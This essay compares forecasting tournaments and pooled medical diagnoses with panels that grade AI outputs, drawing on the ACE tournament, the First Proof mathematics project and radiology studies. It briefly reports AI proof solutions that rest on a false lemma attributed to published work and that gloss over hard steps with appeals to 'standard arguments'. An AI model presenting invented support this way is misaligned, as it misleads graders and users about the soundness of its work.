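# What forecasting tournaments can and cannot teach about staffing panels that grade AI outputs

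## How a forecasting tournament differs from a grading panel

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. A grading panel is a group of people, called graders, whom a laboratory or research team recruits to judge the quality or correctness of an AI system's outputs, which can range from medical advice to long mathematical proofs.

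Tournaments owe much of their reputation to ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation), a geopolitical forecasting contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2011. The winning team selected the top 2% of its forecasters each year and had them work together. These "superforecasters" beat larger, less selected crowds. People who recruit experts to grade AI outputs use this finding to argue for a few excellent graders over a big pool of decent ones. Whether it supports their argument depends on how similar grading is to forecasting.

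### One forecasting question, from posting to score

In February 2012, forecasters in the ACE tournament were asked whether there would be a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China that year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues use this question in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* to show how the tournament worked. "Significant" was defined as at least 20 people infected and five casualties. The question would close on 30 December 2012, or earlier if the outbreak came first. Until then, forecasters could enter a probability and revise it as news came in. At the close, the case count would settle the answer without anyone needing to be persuaded. Resolution is the point at which the true answer becomes known and the organisers can score everyone's judgments against it.

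The tournaments scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, summed over the possible answers. Suppose a forecaster says 75% and the event happens. "Yes" then counts as 1 and "no" as 0, so the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes 75% can expect a score of 0.375 by saying so and 0.5 by claiming certainty, since the certain forecast scores 2 a quarter of the time.

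A good score takes two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters have good calibration if the events to which they give 30% happen about 30% of the time. They have good discrimination if they put higher probabilities on the events that happen than on those that don't. Somebody who answers 30% to every question when 30% of the events occur has perfect calibration and no discrimination, and scores 0.42. A timid forecaster who says 60% for everything that happens and 40% for everything that doesn't has perfect discrimination and poor calibration, and scores 0.32. Timidity is also easier to correct, because anyone who knows about it can adjust the forecasts with arithmetic. Grades can be adjusted the same way if a grader marks everything a notch too low but puts the work in the right order.

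Whenever a question closed, the organisers recalculated all the scores, so forecasters had regular feedback. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the others in the same experimental group, so it made sense to answer only when they expected to beat that average. IARPA chose the questions, so the competing teams could not pick ones that would make them look good.

### One grading item, from AI output to verdict

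First Proof is a project in which mathematicians put unpublished research problems to AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of its unusually careful grading. Mathematicians contributed ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. After a referee had checked each proof, four AI systems had 24 hours to return solutions of up to twelve pages each. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names so that the graders could not tell which system's work they were reading.

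The editors asked the contributors to suggest referees and, after several rounds of invitations, signed up three experts per problem. Two or three of them read each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. They could ask each other for mathematical clarification but had to reach their own judgments. They gave each solution one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. In borderline cases, the editors told referees to call a revision minor if they would trust a competent mathematician's fix without checking it.

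Two referees reviewed one system's solution to a problem in computability theory. One found the mathematics correct and some of the wording hard to follow, and asked for minor revisions. The other rated the solution essentially flawless, despite a misleading summary in the middle of it. The editors read both reports and recorded "minor revisions". That step is aggregation, which means any rule that turns several people's judgments into one. ACE's organisers used a formula and could find out whether it worked, but the editors relied on their own reading of the reports, and no later event will show whether they read them well.

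### Four differences

The deepest difference is that a grading panel has no later event to show whether its judgments were right. Another First Proof problem asks for which values of a probability p a certain inequality about weighted coin flips holds. The contributors could prove it only for p below 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that it holds up to 1/3, and that proving this may be as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. One AI system proved some new special cases, and all three referees recommended minor revisions. No outcome will show whether they were right to be so generous about a partial answer. First Proof's first batch, which had no formal grading, had a more basic problem. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai* recounts that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

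Some grading questions do resolve. A program passes or fails its tests no matter who is grading, although the tests may be poor. A proof in a formal language such as Lean either passes the checking software or doesn't, and people then only have to agree that the formal statement matches what they meant. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, notes that formalization guarantees correctness but takes so much expert labour that data sets stay small. Checking only the final answer takes less labour. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a language model compared an AI system's results on ten research problems with the published answers, which can settle whether the final statement is right but leaves the argument for it ungraded. A referee can also settle that a proof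 is wrong by producing a counterexample, but failing to find a fault settles very little.

Items for a grading panel are also longer and more specialized than forecasting questions. The H5N1 question takes seconds to read, and an educated person who follows the news can have a sensible view on it. The 743 forecasters whom Mellers and colleagues analysed attempted an average of 121 questions each, on topics from Greek debt to North Korean nuclear tests. First Proof's tenth problem concerns graph products of von Neumann algebras, and its contributors estimate that a strong graduate student in that subfield would need two or three weeks to prove the result and write it up. Such an item needs specialists, meaning graders trained in its subfield, because a generalist, an educated grader without that training, can check little of it. So each item gets two or three readers, while a forecasting question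 gets hundreds.

Panels also have to let graders decline to grade an answer. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded AI proofs, could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a solution too convoluted, and the interface of *IMProofBench* (2025) lets graders mark an answer "given up". Neither has an equivalent of the ACE rule about skipped questions, and the worst-written answers may well be the ones that go ungraded.

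Graders also face errors that look plausible, because an AI output, unlike a future event, usually comes with an argument for itself. One solution to the coin-flip problem relied on a lemma presented as a consequence of published work. The lemma is false and does not seem to appear in the works cited. The referees caught this and constructed an explicit counterexample. Abouzaid and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the reports, in which AI solutions worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments".

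Polished but wrong answers readily fool automatic graders. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) documents an AI grader that gave high marks to proofs whose sections and lemmas mirrored the marking scheme while the central claim was false. Gonzalez and colleagues found that one AI judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of proofs where human experts passed 67.7%. Human specialists are harder to fool, but everyone on a panel reads the same polished answer, so they can make the same mistake. In a forecasting tournament, one forecaster's optimism can cancel another's pessimism when their forecasts are averaged. Averaging doesn't help when three graders all trust the same false citation, because they err in the same direction.

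First Proof's organisers came to treat a convincing wrong answer as worse than none. In the third batch, of October 2026, incorrect solutions could receive negative scores, while blanks received zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this design accounts for the burden of reading a wrong proof. One of the five systems declined half the problems and received zero for them.

Finally, graders seldom have an accuracy record, that is, a set of past judgments scored against known answers. ACE forecasters built such records quickly. Mellers and colleagues ranked them after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average participant had attempted only 15, and the best 100 stayed more accurate than the worst 100 on the remaining questions of the two years. First Proof chose its referees for their expertise and reputation. Each referee graded at most four solutions, all to a single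 problem, so even if the correct verdicts were known the next day, the record would be too short to rank anybody. Gonzalez and colleagues also selected graders by credentials, which is sensible, recruiting 48 people with PhD-level training and matching them to problems within the fields in which they publish.

### Estimating, preferring and finding flaws

"Grading" covers several tasks, and they do not all call for the same kind of panel. Sometimes a grader estimates a quantity, as a forecaster does. Gonzalez and colleagues had graders score each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, where 0.25 meant a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 an oversight in the exposition. If the graders' scores scatter around a true value, the average of several will usually be closer to it than a single score.

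Sometimes a grader states a preference. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had specialists rank unlabelled documents by quality, including style and format. Two graders can disagree about such a ranking without either being mistaken. Whoever assembles the panel needs graders whose tastes resemble those of the people who will use the work, and recruiting more graders may help more than recruiting more distinguished ones.

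Sometimes a grader has to find a flaw. Suppose a proof has one fatal gap, and each of three referees, working alone, has a 40% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, but the chance that a majority does is 35%, which is worse than asking one referee. A majority vote discards an objection that only one referee raises. It is better to pass even a single objection to somebody who can check it. First Proof's editors could do this by reading the reports, and Gonzalez and colleagues did it by sending disagreements to a third expert. False alarms also need checking under this rule.

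Many items require graders both to give a score and to find errors. The graders in *QEDBENCH* did both, and a team that averages their scores without looking at the errors they marked may miss a problem that only one grader saw.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Without resolution, the makers of a panel usually report inter-rater agreement: how often two graders give the same verdict. Part of that agreement is luck. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of items correct, entirely at random. Both say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "incorrect" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time without having read anything. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts the luck:

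kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two graders agree on 85% of items, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is this low, despite the high raw agreement, because the graders would agree on 82% of items by chance.

Even a high kappa does not measure how often the graders are right, because two referees who both accept the false lemma agree perfectly. Low agreement, however, proves that there is error. When two graders differ on a yes-or-no item with a true answer, one of them is wrong, so graders who agree 82% of the time cannot average better than 91% accuracy.

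In practice, agreement among experts often has to substitute for truth. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set for automatic graders drawn from First Proof's 39 solutions. The set excludes the output of one error-ridden system and every solution on which the referees disagreed, which leaves 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The labels are probably more reliable as a result, but the test no longer includes the disputed proofs, which were very likely the hardest to judge.

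### The tournament lessons to test

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning team in ACE got its results. Five pieces of advice for panels follow from that work, and each depends on a feature of forecasting that a panel may lack.

1. Choose people by measured accuracy. This needs accuracy records, and so it needs enough items that resolve.
2. Prefer a small elite to a large crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) treats this as a manager's decision whether to keep everybody or only a subset with good past performance. It presupposes that skill carries over from one question to the next, which is less obvious when the next item belongs to another subfield.
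3. Average independent judgments. Random errors cancel if the judges err separately and if the task is an estimate.
4. Weight and extremize. Weighting gives the better judges more say. Extremizing pushes an averaged probability away from 50%, to correct for the caution that averaging produces. If three forecasters each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all three reasons would be more confident than 70%. Doubling the log odds (the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against) turns 70% into about 84%. How hard to push is something one learns from resolved questions.
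5. Let good judges work in teams. This pulls against the third lesson, since people who talk to each other stop erring separately. In ACE the gain from sharing information outweighed the loss, and team members still entered their own forecasts. First Proof's organisers went the other way and limited their referees to questions of clarification.

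## How small groups of top forecasters beat larger crowds in the ACE tournament

The case for small groups of top forecasters rests largely on ACE's last season. The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015, in four seasons of about nine months each, and IARPA paid five university teams to compete. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. By the fourth season, the project had found enough top forecasters to split them between two forecasting systems and, in each system, compare them with a crowd three times as large. Pavel Atanasov, Jens Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock report that comparison in *Crowd Prediction Systems*.

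### Picking the top 2%

The project recruited through email lists, professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests in reasoning and political knowledge. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season earned a gift certificate worth $150 in the first season and $250 after that.

Organisers randomly assigned new volunteers to conditions. Some joined a prediction poll, in which people enter probabilities and receive Brier scores, and a formula combines their forecasts. Poll forecasters worked alone or in teams whose members could talk to each other. Others traded in a prediction market, buying and selling contracts that paid $100 in play money if the event happened and nothing if it didn't. A price of $30 corresponds to a probability of 30%.

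At the end of each season, the organisers ranked forecasters within each condition, by Brier score in the polls and by earnings in the markets. They invited the top 2% to be elite forecasters the next season. Elites kept that status unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the crowd.

Two percent of a thousand volunteers is twenty people, so an organiser needs thousands of recruits to fill even a few elite teams. The project took three seasons to select the 261 elite forecasters who competed in the fourth.

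Identifying top forecasters also took many questions, because luck has a large effect on a short record. If one forecaster always says 75% and another always says 65% for events that each have a 75% chance of happening, the second will have the better average score about 27% of the time after 25 questions and about 10% of the time after 100. With thousands of competitors, many of those at the top of a ranking based on few questions will be there by luck. The tournament's four seasons had 85, 114, 147 and 136 questions that resolved, and half of the questions stayed open for more than 82 days.

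Based on this experience, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, posing at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and then selecting the top 2%. They acknowledge that many organisers can't do this, because their questions take years to resolve or because they can't afford so many.

### The fourth season

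The 139 elites in the polls worked in ten teams of 12 to 16, and another 122 elites traded in their own market. The organisers placed 430 other forecasters in ordinary team polls and 404 in an ordinary market. About 62% of these 834 people had joined the project that season, so most of the crowd had no accuracy record yet, and only some had competed before and missed the cut.

Every day the researchers turned each group's judgments into a single probability per question. In the markets this was the last price before midnight. In the polls it was either a simple average of everyone's latest forecasts or a weighted formula. They scored these probabilities daily and averaged the scores over the life of each question, so a group that was right early did better than one that caught up in the last week. The average scores across the 136 resolved questions are below, and lower is better.

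| Group | People assigned | Method of combining | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 139 | Weighted formula | 0.156 |
| Elite teams | 139 | Simple average | 0.166 |
| Ordinary teams | 430 | Weighted formula | 0.203 |
| Ordinary teams | 430 | Simple average | 0.228 |
| Elite market | 122 | Market price | 0.173 |
| Ordinary market | 404 | Market price | 0.215 |

The elites' Brier score was 23% lower than the crowd's in the polls and 20% lower in the markets. The difference in accuracy between polls and markets was much smaller and not statistically significant. The pattern also held with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

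Who made the forecasts also mattered more than how they were combined. Replacing the crowd with elites improved the simple average's score by 0.062, while replacing the crowd's simple average with the weighted formula improved its score by 0.025. The elites' simple average therefore scored 0.166, better than the 0.203 the crowd achieved with the best available formula (lower is better).

Fewer elites would have done nearly as well. The researchers drew random pairs of the ten elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in each pair, and took simple averages of their forecasts. The pairs had a mean score of 0.176, 6% worse than all ten teams together, and every pair beat the weighted forecast of the full crowd. But the average elite answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each, so a pair of teams still supplied about 17 to 20 attentive forecasters per question. The researchers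 cite earlier work that suggests having at least five to ten. They did not simulate groups of two or three people, which is the number of referees who read each solution in First Proof.

The elites' lead of 0.047 is also an average over many questions. Scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 between questions, roughly six times the lead, so anyone who compared the two groups on only a handful of questions could easily have missed the lead or found the opposite.

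The way the organisers formed the groups also limits the comparison. They moved the best forecasters out of the crowd and into the elite groups, so the season compared the elites with everyone else. An undivided crowd might have come closer to matching the elites if a formula had given its best members heavy weights.

### Where the elites' advantage came from

Statisticians can split an average Brier score into three parts:

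Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the different outcomes occurred, so it is the same for everybody who faces the same questions. On the 136 questions it was 0.61. The elite teams had a calibration error of 0.009 and a discrimination of 0.44, which gives 0.18. The ordinary teams had a calibration error of 0.008 and a discrimination of 0.37, which gives 0.25. (Both totals are higher than in the table because this breakdown gives no partial credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers, such as a set of price ranges.)

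So the elite teams were no better calibrated than the crowd, and their whole advantage was discrimination.

The weighted formula may have produced the tie in calibration, since extremizing corrects for poor calibration. The markets are a useful check because the researchers did not extremize the prices there. Elite traders had a calibration error of 0.021, worse than the 0.011 of ordinary traders, but still won easily because they had better discrimination (0.43 against 0.38).

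Individual forecasters differed in the same way. Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 people who had forecast alone, and split each person's questions at random into two sets. Discrimination on one set had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy on the other, and calibration had a correlation of 0.36. Most of these forecasters were already reasonably well calibrated, so calibration did less to distinguish the best ones.

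Correcting the crowd's forecasts for bias would therefore not have closed the gap. The corresponding skill in a grading panel is telling sound work from flawed work, and the ACE results suggest that this is the skill a panel improves by picking the right people.

### How the weighted formula works

The formula first discards older forecasts. For the fourth season, the researchers kept roughly the most recent 20% of the crowd's forecasts on a question and the most recent 73% of the elites'. They don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that elites revised so often that fewer of their forecasts were out of date.

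Next, the formula gives each remaining forecaster a weight, based mainly on their accuracy record. Frequent updating, time spent on the platform and high scores on the entry tests also add weight, though the researchers found these less important. The most accurate forecaster received about 16 times the weight of a forecaster with a median record in the ordinary teams, and about 13 times in the elite teams.

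The last step is extremizing. If p is the weighted average, the final forecast is:

final forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Applying the exponent a is the same as multiplying the log odds of the average forecast by a. The average stays the same when a is 1, moves away from 50% when a is above 1, and moves towards 50% when a is below 1. The researchers used 1.5 for the ordinary teams and 1.32 for the elite teams.

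Suppose that five forecasts remain after the first step. The best forecaster in the crowd says 75% and has a weight of 16. Four forecasters with median records say 50% and have a weight of 1 each. The simple average of the five is 55%. The weighted average is (16 × 75% + 4 × 50%) / 20, or 70%. With a = 1.5, 0.7 becomes 0.586 and 0.3 becomes 0.164, so the final forecast is 0.586 / (0.586 + 0.164), or 78%. That is 23 percentage points above the simple average, almost entirely because of one person's forecast. Real questions had far more forecasters, so no individual had that much influence, but the example shows how much the formula depends on the accuracy records behind the weights.

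Extremizing also carries risk. Moving a forecast from 70% to 78% improves the Brier score from 0.18 to about 0.10 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.98 to about 1.22 if it doesn't. The change improves the score on average only if events that get a weighted average of 70% happen more than about 74% of the time.

The project could check such frequencies because its questions resolved. At the start of each season, the researchers fitted every setting in the formula to the results of all earlier seasons, first the cutoff for old forecasts, then the weights, then the exponent. The fourth season's settings came from the 346 questions that had resolved in the first three. These settings suited only the full group, so the researchers used simple averages when they tested smaller sets of elite teams.

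Settings learned from past seasons carried over well. When the researchers extremized the elite market's prices after the fact, an exponent of 1.32, the best value for the previous season's market, improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161. The best exponent in hindsight, 1.75, gave 0.158. The earlier season's exponent therefore achieved most of the available gain, although the questions were of the same kind and the forecasters came from the same project.

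In the fourth season, the formula improved on the simple average of the same people's forecasts by 11% for the crowd and 6% for the elites. Mellers and colleagues (2019) credit it with beating the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%, but the control group was a separate condition, so that margin probably includes the effects of better forecasters, training and teamwork.

The way forecasts were combined could still decide a close contest. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and others randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to polls or markets over two earlier seasons and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts, but team polls beat the markets once the researchers applied weighting and extremizing. They wrote in *Scientific American* that this surprised them.

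### How stable the rankings were

Selecting people by accuracy makes sense only if those who do well in one season tend to do well in the next. The researchers checked this for forecasters who stayed in the same system for two consecutive seasons without reaching the elite. The correlation between a person's rank in one season and in the next was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets. Someone who finished ahead of 90% of the others in one season could therefore expect to finish ahead of about 65% in the next season in the polls, or about 58% in the markets.

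Ranking forecasters by market earnings is noisier than ranking them by Brier score, because one big bet can largely determine a trader's earnings for the season, whereas no single question can add more than 2 to a forecaster's total Brier score. The very best traders were still skilled forecasters. In the third season, when all the elites worked together in team polls, those who had qualified through market earnings were as accurate as those who had qualified through Brier scores.

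Other estimates of stability are much higher. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year and the next across all forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein got 0.74 when they compared the two random halves of each person's questions.

The 0.38 correlation leaves out everyone who reached the elite, and cutting off the top of a range usually lowers a correlation. The 0.74 compares questions that the same person answered over the same period, so it doesn't reflect changes between seasons, such as a new job that leaves less time for the news. The season-to-season figures are more relevant to whether last year's best forecasters will be good next year, and the correlation for a full pool of forecasters is probably nearer to 0.65 than to 0.38.

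Either figure is enough to justify how the project selected forecasters, because it chose more than a hundred at a time. Some of them had just been lucky, but their errors had little effect on the group's average. The same correlation is weaker support for choosing two or three people, because one lucky pick would be a large part of the panel.

Accuracy also seems to carry over between topics. In an earlier study by Tetlock, which Atanasov and Himmelstein summarize, political experts who discriminated well inside their specialty also tended to discriminate well outside it, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation for calibration was 0.39. Both correlations are modest, and they come from political forecasts, where the specialties are much more alike than the branches of mathematics.

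### Selection and teamwork

Besides having better records than the crowd, the elite forecasters teamed up with each other in the polls and were invited to workshops on university campuses. Members of elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Some of their lead may have come from this treatment, but the season had no group of top forecasters without it to compare them with.

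*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters' accuracy held up two years in a row. The organisers had good reason to expect part of the lead to vanish through regression toward the mean, because people chosen for an extreme result usually do less well the next time, when some of the result was luck. Mellers and her co-authors conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and they list ability, practice at the task, motivation and an enriched environment as causes that reinforce each other.

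A result from the third season suggests the same thing. Elites returning for a second year had individual Brier scores about 0.025 better than newly qualified elites. Either they were more rigorously selected or they had learned from a year among other elites, and the data don't show which. Kokotajlo's figure that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next is ambiguous for the same reason, since by the second year they were working with one another.

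The market results are the best evidence that selection explains much of the elites' advantage. Elite traders worked independently, and 82 of the 122 had spent the previous season in ordinary markets rather than on an elite team. They still beat the ordinary market by 20%, close to the elites' 23% lead in the polls. This doesn't isolate selection perfectly, because traders learn from each other through the price and the elite traders were also invited to workshops. But if teamwork had been the main cause, their lead in the markets would probably have been much smaller.

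Elites were not randomly assigned to polls or markets. Elites from the third season could choose, and 85 of 107 chose polls. New elites mostly stayed in the kind of system they came from. This weakens the comparison between elite polls and elite markets, because the forecasters who preferred polls may have slightly improved the polls' results. It matters less for the comparison between elites and the crowd, because elites beat the crowd in both systems.

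The organisers chose the 2% cutoff to suit the number of forecasters and questions they had. Because they treated the top 2% differently from the other forecasters, nobody can reconstruct how a top 5% would have performed, but the researchers expect it would have done almost as well.

### Credentials and accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein tested whether something on a CV could help select forecasters when past accuracy is hard to measure. Using the same 515 forecasters, they correlated each person's average Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, with a list of possible predictors. The correlation was 0.01 for holding an advanced degree and 0.00 for forecasters' ratings of their own expertise. It was 0.10, in the expected direction, for a test of political knowledge, and reached about 0.27 for tests of reasoning ability. The correlation with accuracy on other questions reached 0.74.

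In Tetlock's earlier study, experts who advised governments and gave interviews more often tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33.

Professional status didn't help much. Kokotajlo quotes an estimate that the Good Judgment Project beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25 or 30%. Superforecasters beat the project's own market of volunteers by about the same margin, which would put the analysts roughly level with the volunteers. This comparison is a weak test of expertise, because analysts tend to specialize and the questions covered the whole world.

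The zeros are limited evidence that education doesn't matter, because every volunteer had at least a bachelor's degree and many had postgraduate training. Among people this well educated, another degree can make little difference even if education matters a great deal in the wider population. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140, where IQ would probably seem to matter little.

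Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which people predicted whether clinical trials would succeed, a task closer to the work of a specialist grader. Physicians who had worked on a trial were slightly less accurate about it than independent observers, although the difference was not significant. The h-index, which measures how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work, did not correlate with accuracy in that study and had a correlation of 0.15 in another.

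These physicians were predicting the trial's result, though, and were not asked to find mistakes in its design or analysis. Credentials may be needed to find people who can read a specialized proof at all, yet still be a poor guide to which of them will grade it best.

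## When pooling doctors' diagnoses improves on the best doctor

Medical diagnosis resembles grading more closely than geopolitical forecasting does. A trained person studies a complicated item, such as a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and gives a verdict. Unlike most grades, the verdict can usually be checked later. *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023), a study of breast screening in Sweden, England and Norway, counts a case as cancer if a tissue sample tests positive, either after the screening or before the next one is due. Researchers can therefore test whether several doctors together beat the best doctor among them. Beating the best doctor is harder than beating the average one, and it is the comparison that matters to somebody choosing between one excellent grader and several decent ones.

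### Which groups beat their best member

In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used a test in which 101 American radiologists judged 182 mammograms with known true status. Each mammogram had 92 independent readings on average. The researchers drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined their verdicts by computer, so the members never discussed a case.

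The researchers tested three rules. Under a majority rule, the group recalls a woman for more tests if most members would. A quorum rule replaces the 50% threshold with one between the rates at which radiologists recall women with cancer and healthy women. In this test those rates were 76.2% and 33.6%, so the halfway point is about 55%. A weighted quorum also gives more weight to radiologists with better accuracy records, as the formula in the ACE tournament did for forecasters.

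On average, all three rules beat the best radiologist in the group. The weighted quorum did slightly better than the plain quorum, which did better than the majority rule, and the gains levelled off at about nine members. With a suitable threshold, five radiologists could catch 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms as one radiologist, or cut the false alarm rate to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers.

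These are averages over thousands of random groups, so some groups may have done worse than their best member would have alone. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) looked for such groups in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*. They used the same mammogram readings and added 40 dermatologists' judgments of 108 skin lesions, for more than 20,000 diagnoses in total. They simulated groups under a majority rule and under a confidence rule, which adopts the most confident doctor's diagnosis.

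Pooling beat the best doctor when the group's members were similarly accurate, and did worse when their accuracy differed too much. This held for both kinds of cancer, for different group sizes and for both rules. The paper explains this by counting how often the group overrules its best member when that member is right and when that member is wrong.

Applying this condition requires some idea of how accurate each doctor is. Accuracy records are the most direct evidence. A grading panel without records can still identify its likely best members by how often each one agrees with the others, which is a good guide to accuracy in yes-or-no tasks where people are right more often than not. When graders are usually wrong, agreement is misleading because it favours those who make the common mistake.

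### How a majority overrules a better doctor

Suppose one doctor is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no cases, her two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, and all three make errors independently. A majority vote differs from the best doctor's verdict only when both colleagues disagree with her.

- She is right and both colleagues are wrong in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of cases.
- She is wrong and both colleagues are right in 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of cases.

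Suppose three doctors settle a yes-or-no diagnosis by majority vote, each making errors independently, and the best of them is right 90% of the time. If the other two are each right 60% of the time, the vote overturns the best doctor's correct diagnosis in 14.4% of cases and corrects a wrong one in 3.6%, so the group is right only 79.2% of the time. If the other two are each right 85% of the time, the vote overturns a correct diagnosis in 2.0% of cases and corrects a wrong one in 7.2%, so the group is right 95.2% of the time.

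Two colleagues improve on the best doctor if their odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed hers. A doctor who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so two equally accurate colleagues must each have odds better than 3 to 1, which means being right more than 75% of the time. Two colleagues at 80% would still help her, so the doctors' accuracy only has to be loosely similar. The requirement gets stricter as the best doctor gets better. If she is right 99% of the time, the two colleagues must each be right more than about 91% of the time.

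Weighting votes by accuracy can keep a group from doing worse than its best doctor. Wolf and colleagues weighted each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. A doctor who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and two colleagues who are right 60% of the time get 0.41 each. The two can never outvote her, so the group does exactly as well as she does alone. Two colleagues at 80% get 1.39 each, so together they can outvote her, as they should. This works only if the weights reflect true accuracy, and a short record can make a lucky doctor look excellent.

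### Groups of doctors against one specialist

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that groups of doctors from outside a specialty beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. This well-known result seems to contradict the similar-accuracy condition.

The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases and others submit ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave one point to a person's first diagnosis, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third and so on, then added up the points across the group. They counted a group or an individual as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. On 1,572 cases, individuals were right 62.5% of the time, pairs about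 75% and groups of nine 85.6%.

In the 166 cases where individual specialists could be compared with groups of doctors from other fields, the specialists were right 66.3% of the time. Pairs of non-specialists were right 77.7% of the time, and groups of nine non-specialists 85.5%.

But individual doctors from other fields were right 63.9% of the time, only 2.4 percentage points behind the specialists. Since the doctors were similarly accurate, the result is what Kurvers and colleagues would predict. It doesn't show that a crowd can replace a specialist who is much better than its members. Accuracy also differed little between fully qualified physicians (63.9%) and doctors still in training (65.5%), although medical students were clearly worse, at 55.8%.

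The study's scoring and its answer key call for some caution. Pooling helps a group fill its top three with plausible candidates, which gives it an advantage over a doctor who submits only one diagnosis. The scoring can't be the main explanation, though, because groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points when each person and each group gave only one diagnosis. The correct diagnosis was the case author's own answer rather than a biopsy result. Researchers also had to decide whether, say, an overactive parathyroid gland and a benign tumour of that gland count as the same diagnosis. Two of them compared their decisions on sets of test cases and reached a kappa of 0.70, which is good but well short of perfect agreement.

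### Later studies

Later studies have mostly confirmed that pooling beats the average doctor. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* used software to match and pool free-text diagnoses on 1,333 Human Dx cases. Accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten, according to the Max Planck Society's *Collective intelligence makes fewer diagnostic errors*. *The potential of collective intelligence in emergency medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) pooled the votes of medical students, and accuracy rose by 22 percentage points with groups of five.

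Blanchard et al. (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, tested family doctors in groups of three to nine. Choosing the group's most common diagnosis was more accurate than relying on either the average member or the most senior one. Experience did not reliably predict accuracy in this study, so the most senior member may not have been the most accurate, which makes this an easier comparison than the one Kurvers and colleagues made.

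Gommers and colleagues report a more disappointing result, from 3.59 million real screening examinations. Two people read each mammogram in the three countries' programmes. The researchers sorted readers by how many cancers each reader found and how many women each flagged, then estimated the effect of pairing readers with similar or opposite records. No arrangement did significantly better than random pairing. Every reader has to read a share of the mammograms, so a scheme that creates some strong pairs also creates weak ones, which roughly cancel out the gains.

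This result doesn't refute the similar-accuracy condition, because the researchers measured whole programmes and did not test whether each pair beat its better member. They also counted a pair as flagging a case if either reader did, which differs from a majority vote. But it suggests that a panel with a fixed set of graders and a fixed workload has little to gain from choosing pairs carefully.

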